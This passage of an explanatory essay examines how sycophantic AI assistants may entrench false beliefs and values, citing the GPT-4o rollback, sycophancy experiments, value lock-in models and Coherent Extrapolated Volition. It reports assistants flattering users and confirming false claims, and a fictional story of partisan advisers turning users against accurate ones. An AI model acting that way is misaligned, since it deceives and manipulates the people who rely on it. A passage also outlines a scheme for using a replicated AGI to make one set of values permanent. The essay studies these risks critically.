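Self-determination is also a reason to be suspicious of a change in values that rests on false information. If the housing voter comes to want separation for its own sake after an assistant has confirmed the crime claim for years, nobody has forced the voter to want it. But the voter was trying to work out how to live in the town as it really is, and the assistant's answers made that impossible. The change would be easier to defend as the voter's own if the assistant had shown the records and the voter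 had understood them and still wanted separation. It could still be a change for the worse, because legitimacy depends on how someone came to hold a value, not on whether the value is good.

Under Ammann's account, preventing a legitimate value change is also a harm. An assistant that has learned the voter's opinions and always answers in line with them may keep the voter from reconsidering them. The voter's values stay the same, so a researcher who looked only for changes would find nothing wrong.

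The account is hardest to apply when people ask for the influence. Many of the users who wanted Claude to confirm their suspicions chose to ask, and kept asking. Self-determination comes in degrees, and nobody has proposed a way to measure it in a transcript. A practical test might be whether the assistant withheld or distorted something the person would have wanted to know before making up their mind. The "CONFIRMED" answers would fail this test and a persuasive argument could still pass, but applying it requires guessing what the person would have wanted.

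### Remedies and their results

Withdrawing a bad model was the only remedy that clearly changed what users received. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, which it describes as more balanced. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These promises are sensible responses to what went wrong, but OpenAI's statement includes no results from them.

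Two easier remedies did little to help. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and found no reliable difference in how much sycophancy affected people's judgment. They also told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The first group trusted the reply less but was influenced just as much, so a label saying "written by AI" is unlikely to help. A warning that assistants tend to agree with their users might do better, since a general warning gave some protection against political persuasion, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test one.

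Better training targets are still mostly proposals. Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on how people fare in the long run and having them periodically check in with users about how they use the assistant. The preference model neither rewards nor penalizes distortion, which suggests that developers would have to penalize it explicitly. Cheng and colleagues doubt that competition alone will lead companies to do so, because users prefer the sycophantic version. They want regulators to require tests before release.

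### The case for assistants

The GPT-4o episode is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of the incentives. OpenAI began to reverse the update within three days of completing its release, even though trial users had liked it. A company that cares about its reputation has reasons to avoid obvious flattery, and users may leave an assistant whose advice keeps turning out badly. These pressures work best where mistakes soon become apparent, as in software, and are weaker where the user may never discover the mistake, as with a false belief about a neighbour's motives.

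Assistants can also correct errors on a large scale. In several of the experiments in the previous section, conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories. Cheng and colleagues' study used the same kind of technology with different instructions, and people were readier to apologize after talking to the critical chatbot than to the sycophantic one. For someone surrounded by people who repeat the crime claim, an assistant that cites the police records may be the only source that disagrees. Whether assistants on balance leave people with truer or falser beliefs depends on how often they correct false beliefs and how often they reinforce them, so a count of distorted conversations alone is not enough to tell.

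Finally, people may want to defer. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring is not harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and patients defer to doctors, whose training and code of ethics discourage them from abusing that deference. Someone with no time to study a ballot measure might reasonably ask an assistant which option fits the values they already hold, and vote more in line with those values than they would have alone.

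This defence assumes that people know what they are deferring to. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often thought they were getting a second opinion, and described the sycophantic replies as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the replies had only repeated their own view.

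## When mistaken values could become permanent

Harmful changes in a population's values have always been able to fade over generations, because the people who hold those values die and their children may think differently. *Value lock-in* would prevent this by fixing one set of values in society's institutions or AI systems for a very long time. If it happened while many people held values they had acquired through false beliefs, values that might otherwise have faded could become permanent.

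The argument has four premises:

- A false picture of the world can persist across a whole population.
- Living with it changes people's final values, or how much weight they give them.
- That change outlasts the correction of the false picture.
- People set up very long-lasting institutions or AI systems before the change has faded.

The premise about persistence has the best support, since some Germans still believed half a century later what Nazi schools had taught them. The evidence that false beliefs change final values is much weaker. Habit, moralization and new social circles could all cause such a change, but no study has isolated a false belief as the cause. There is even less evidence that the change lasts after the belief is corrected, because nobody has measured people's values before, during and after they held a false belief for a long time. The premise about lasting institutions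 is a forecast.

Suppose only the premise about persistence is true. The voter's town believes the false crime claim for decades, but its residents care about safety and fairness as much as ever. They can still do lasting damage if they permanently bar the immigrant group from public housing, because the rule will stay in force after they learn the truth. If the rule instead requires the housing authority to keep residents safe and treat everyone fairly, the exclusion will end once the authority accepts the police records. When only beliefs are wrong, people can protect themselves by committing to their aims rather than to particular means, and by leaving a way to revise the rules.

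Neither precaution works if the residents have come to value separation for its own sake. They would then list it among their aims, and no police record would count against it. They also would not want to use a revision clause.

### Why one set of values might last

*AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the usual definition of global value lock-in. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Under the report's definition, lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to move outside that range.

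Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, builds on that report. MacAskill points out that lock-in can happen even when change is possible. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never do.

The obvious reply is that nothing in history has lasted, so nothing will. MacAskill answers that rulers have lost control of the future for particular reasons. They die, they can't decide what the next generation will value, and they can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. Advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles. A dominant government that wanted to make a constitution permanent could proceed like this:

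1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put the AGI in charge of the country, or make every military and police robot obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether the versions in use have drifted from their goals.

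American courts argue about what the authors of the Constitution meant. With this system, as MacAskill puts it, they could ask the authors.

Other technologies could have similar effects. A dictator could live indefinitely as a digital copy, or fill the army with copies of himself. Most future minds may be AIs, and their makers will choose what those AIs want. People may also learn to edit their own minds. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. Such an edit would directly make a false belief permanent, whether or not the belief had changed anyone's values. A correction test could never begin, because the person could not accept the correction.

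Such a regime might also face fewer shocks. New inventions have often overturned old orders, but a civilization that has invented nearly everything will produce few more. A single world power would have no rivals to pressure it.

Which values last could be decided before any of this technology exists. A government that can secure its position for 10 years may use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A value that people hold at the start could therefore last, even if nobody can build anything permanent yet.

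MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how good the future could turn out to be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgment, not the output of a model. The hardest technical step in locking in values is training the AGI, because developers can't yet give a system exactly the goals they intend and be sure it will keep them. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky counted lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later filled in much of the detail, and it makes lock-in look technically possible. It is much harder to say whether anyone will do it, and with which values.

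### People and a chatbot that learn from each other

Lock-in might also happen without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which companies train language models on what people write, people pick up beliefs from the models, and the next models learn from those people.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In the voter's town it could be the immigrant group's share of violent crime. Everyone makes a new measurement in each round, with some random error. Their confidence is the *precision* of their estimate, which is 1 divided by its variance. After t measurements that each have variance σ², the precision a person has from their own evidence is:

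p = t ÷ σ²

People also listen to the AI, and the AI listens to them. Each adds some of the other's precision to their own:

person's new precision = p + λ₂ × AI's precision

AI's new precision = p + λ₁ × (N − 1) × person's precision

Here λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, and λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person. With a trust of 1, the listener accepts the other's confidence in full, and with a trust of 0.1, the listener counts a tenth of it. Each person and the AI form a new estimate by averaging their own evidence with what they have heard, weighting each by its precision.

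The mistake is double counting. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it earlier. They become more confident, the AI learns from their greater confidence, and they hear it back again. Over one round trip, from people to the AI and back, the borrowed precision grows by a factor of:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is more than 1, borrowed precision grows exponentially while a person's own evidence grows by the same small amount each round. New measurements soon count for almost nothing, and the group settles on a wrong figure with ever-increasing confidence. With 100 people and one AI, this happens whenever both kinds of trust are above 0.1. (The published theorem says that people's private estimates never reach the truth, which can't be right, since averaging more and more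 independent measurements does reach it. The proof is about the combined estimates.)

"Wrong" here only means not exactly right. Suppose both kinds of trust are 0.2, so that the factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Evidence that arrives one round trip later then ends up with about a quarter of the weight, so the first few rounds determine the result. But those rounds combine the measurements of 100 people, whose random errors largely cancel. The group would typically miss the truth by less than a tenth of the error in one person's measurement. The loop becomes dangerous if the early measurements all err in the same direction, as they might after years of propaganda, because it would preserve that error even after better evidence arrived.

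The condition is also easy to meet only because the AI adds up everyone's confidence as if each person knew something separate. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1 ÷ (N − 1), and the factor would shrink to λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's evidence more than their own, whatever the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues accept that people discount opinions more as a group grows, and that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

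The trap also isn't permanent in the model if trust can change. If people became sceptical enough to bring the factor below 1, the borrowed precision would shrink with every round, and new evidence would eventually outweigh it. The proof that covers changing trust assumes that trust always stays above this threshold.

Developers might be able to reduce the double counting too. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), researchers trained models to consider where reports come from, then fed the models' own conclusions back to them through simulated people who added no new evidence. The training reduced drift and errors by 65 to 77 per cent in one family of models and by 79 to 91 per cent in another, depending on the measure.

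### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority that had access to the group's opinions and was played by the same model. They debated four subjects, including whether population decline is good for the young and whether the late Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring. A larger model rated every opinion from 0 to 1. On each subject, the group's opinions converged near either 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on Ginsburg started in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was at about 0.9.

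The instructions explain some of this. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and required them to take an unambiguous stance, which discourages middle positions. The simulated people also got no new evidence. The questions mix facts with moral judgment, so the result shows that the group agreed, but can't show that it agreed on something false.

Real people's beliefs are probably harder to change. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compared people with language models standing in for them and found that people changed their beliefs less. The mechanism is also in some doubt. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups of language models that started out mostly wrong settled on a confident wrong answer, while groups that started out mostly right settled on the truth. Neither hiding the members' confidence from each other nor enlarging the group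 from 6 to 24 changed this. The majority's view mattered in those groups, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' equations the damage comes from confidence.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts users mentioned, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If conversation with AI narrows people's thinking, variety should fall over time, and faster after each new version of the model, which had learned from more recent human data.

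The results were mixed. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. But the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could test. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, though only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = .07). Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

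Even a clear drop would not reveal much about beliefs, because the measure counts which subjects people mention, not which side they take. A message to ChatGPT in favour of immigration counts the same as one against it. People could also talk about fewer subjects because they have learned what a chatbot is good for.

### From beliefs to values

Qiu and colleagues call the phenomenon "value lock-in" in a summary for general readers, but their equations describe people estimating a quantity that has a true value. The equations have no term like w, the weight the housing voter gives to fairness. The model therefore supports the premise that a false picture can persist, but it has no bearing on whether that picture changes what people care about.

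In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind represent a person's values as a point in space. A second point represents the values that would work best in current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. People move towards it as they learn from experience, but each person's AI assistant pulls them back towards its picture of their values, which is based on how they were in the past.

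Suppose that conditions change at a steady rate and that everyone in a group has the same values, so that neighbours exert no pull. The equations then imply that people trail behind by a constant distance:

distance = (rate of change ÷ speed of learning) × (1 + assistant's pull ÷ assistant's speed of updating)

If the assistant pulls four times as strongly as it updates its picture, people end up five times as far behind as they would be without it. They may not notice, because in this model they use an assistant more when it matches their current values, whether or not those values suit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. They conclude that assistants should keep adapting, since an assistant with a fixed picture risks locking in its user's values.

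The model does not include false beliefs, and it makes a large assumption about morality, that some set of values fits the conditions best. But it suggests how a change in values could outlast a correction. Suppose the voter used an assistant during the years they believed the crime claim, and it learned how much they wanted separation. After the police records change the voter's mind about crime, the assistant may still choose news, draft letters and suggest neighbourhoods to suit the voter's earlier values. Companies that reward assistants for approval and return visits would have little reason to prevent this.

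### If errors become cheap to correct

The main objection is that the same technology will make it easy to correct false beliefs. Chatbots have already weakened long-held conspiracy beliefs, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the effect lasted at least two months. A much better assistant could find the police records, explain them patiently and answer each of the voter's doubts at almost no cost. If everyone had one, few false beliefs would survive for decades, and people would probably discover their mistakes before writing anything permanent.

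This objection is serious because it undermines the best-supported premise. All the evidence that false beliefs last for generations comes from times when nobody could consult such an assistant. The objection is weaker against the premise that a change in values outlasts correction. If the voter already wants separation for its own sake, even a perfect explanation of the crime figures won't remove that desire.

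Making false beliefs easy to correct also helps only the people who want them corrected. A short piece of speculative fiction imagines that by 2028 people choose among AI advisers that share their politics. The most accurate adviser is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and says things people don't want to hear. A partisan rival becomes very good at persuading its own users to distrust the accurate one. All the advisers get better at helping with everyday decisions, but the camps increasingly disagree on larger questions, and the advisers compete for the people who haven't yet chosen one. Eventually almost everyone with money or influence has settled on an adviser, and the advisers divide the future among themselves by negotiation.

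Parts of the story fit what researchers have found, though the story itself is not evidence. People trusted a sycophantic chatbot more than a critical one and often called it objective. It also seems easy to build an adviser that never changes its position. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that giving a language model a simple prior belief could make it accept whatever others told it, reject everything, or respond somewhere in between. In groups of such models, dislodging an established belief was harder than preventing it, so accurate advisers would do the most good if people had them before the false belief spread.

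One objection to this story is that some mistakes harm the people who make them. An adviser that is wrong about medicine or investments will lose users, and it may be hard to make an adviser that reasons well about those subjects but badly about politics. So far, the leading assistants also serve people of all political views. The objection is probably right about errors that harm the believer, but it is much less convincing about errors that harm others. In the housing ballot, most of the harm falls on the families who can't get a flat, and the voter could believe the crime claim for life without being harmed by it.

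### What people would want if they knew more

Another proposal is to have an AI act on what people would want if they were better informed, so that their present mistakes do no harm. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known version. It defines a person's *extrapolated volition* as what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further in the company of others. An AI would work this out for all of humanity and act where the answers agree. Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting point, from which humanity could choose something better.

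In the simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but defeat his purpose, since he wanted the box only for the diamond. Learning where the diamond is would completely correct his mistake, and the same is true whenever someone wants a thing only as a means to an end.

The housing voter's score, H − w × U, shows the limit of this method. Better information corrects H, the harm the plan would prevent, and U, its unfairness to the group, but not w, the weight the voter gives to that unfairness. Suppose years of believing the crime claim had lowered w from 1 to 0.2. With the true figures of 1 unit of harm and 4 of unfairness, the score would be 1 − 0.2 × 4 = +0.2, and the voter would still support the plan. An AI that went only by what this voter would want with all the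 facts would exclude the group.

Yudkowsky's second example shows how a value can outlast the false belief it developed alongside. Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him. But Fred's people believe in celestial beings of pure energy who hate nobody, and Fred hopes to become one. He later learns that these beings are a myth, yet his wish to be free of hatred keeps growing. Yudkowsky counts that wish as part of what Fred really wants, and as a reason not to help him kill Steve.

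Most readers will agree, which means they don't reject a value merely because its holder came to it through a false belief. By the same standard, if the voter's wish for separation survives the discovery that the crime claim was false, as Fred's wish survives the end of the myth, extrapolation can't exclude it for that reason alone.

Yudkowsky's definition offers a way to undo such a change, since it also takes into account the kind of person someone wishes to be. A voter who is ashamed of having learned to care less about fairness would want the change undone, and extrapolation would remove it. This works if the voter has kept some higher standard by which to judge the change. A voter who now thinks their earlier concern was naive, and is glad to have lost it, would keep the change. Growing up further with others might help, because the voter would have to live with the families the plan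 excludes and hear their side, but it might not if most of the others had believed the same claim.

Combining everyone's wishes protects a minority view only up to a point. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 per cent of people wanted one thing and 20 per cent another, the majority might shut the minority out. A false belief that had changed a whole population's values could therefore survive the process. He also accepts that reasonable ways of defining the extrapolation might lead to different answers, and suggests that a "Last Judge" might check the outcome and be able to veto it. This would be a useful safeguard unless the judge had been taught the same false belief.

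A deeper difficulty is how much of a person would remain after so much improvement. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a modern computer scientist absorbed by an abstract puzzle. If experience can change what people want that much, there may be no single answer to what somebody would want after learning more. The answer could depend on what they learned first, and someone raised on propaganda learned the propaganda first.

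### How much would be built in

The danger also depends on timing. Suppose that a false belief has changed a population's values, that people then accept the truth, and that the change starts to fade by half in every fixed period, its half-life. The share left when people set up a permanent institution is:

share left = 0.5^(years since the correction ÷ half-life)

If a change in values has a half-life of 20 years and an institution becomes permanent after 5, then 0.5^0.25, or about 84 per cent, of the change remains at that point. The institution would make that share permanent, even though the change had been fading.

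| Half-life of the change | Fixed after 5 years | Fixed after 20 years | Fixed after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 0.1% | Almost nothing |
| 20 years | 84% | 50% | 13% |
| 60 years | 94% | 79% | 50% |

These half-lives are invented, because nobody has measured how quickly a change of values caused by a false belief fades. If the change disappears within a couple of years, as most effects in the experiments did, the danger is small unless people act very quickly. If it takes a generation to disappear, a period of fast AI progress could end long before the values recover.

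The assumption of steady halving may also be too optimistic. The gap between East and West Germans over the welfare state narrowed for a few years, but then almost stopped narrowing except as younger people replaced older ones. Where the fading of mistaken values depends on that replacement, longer lives or deliberately designed successors would slow it down. The technologies that MacAskill describes could therefore do damage in two ways, by making institutions permanent and by keeping alive the generation that holds the mistaken values.

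On the other hand, delay helps a lot. If the change has a half-life of 20 years, waiting another 20 years before making anything permanent would halve the share of the change that gets built in. Rules that expire would have the same effect, unless those in power use the extra time to make sure the rules are renewed.
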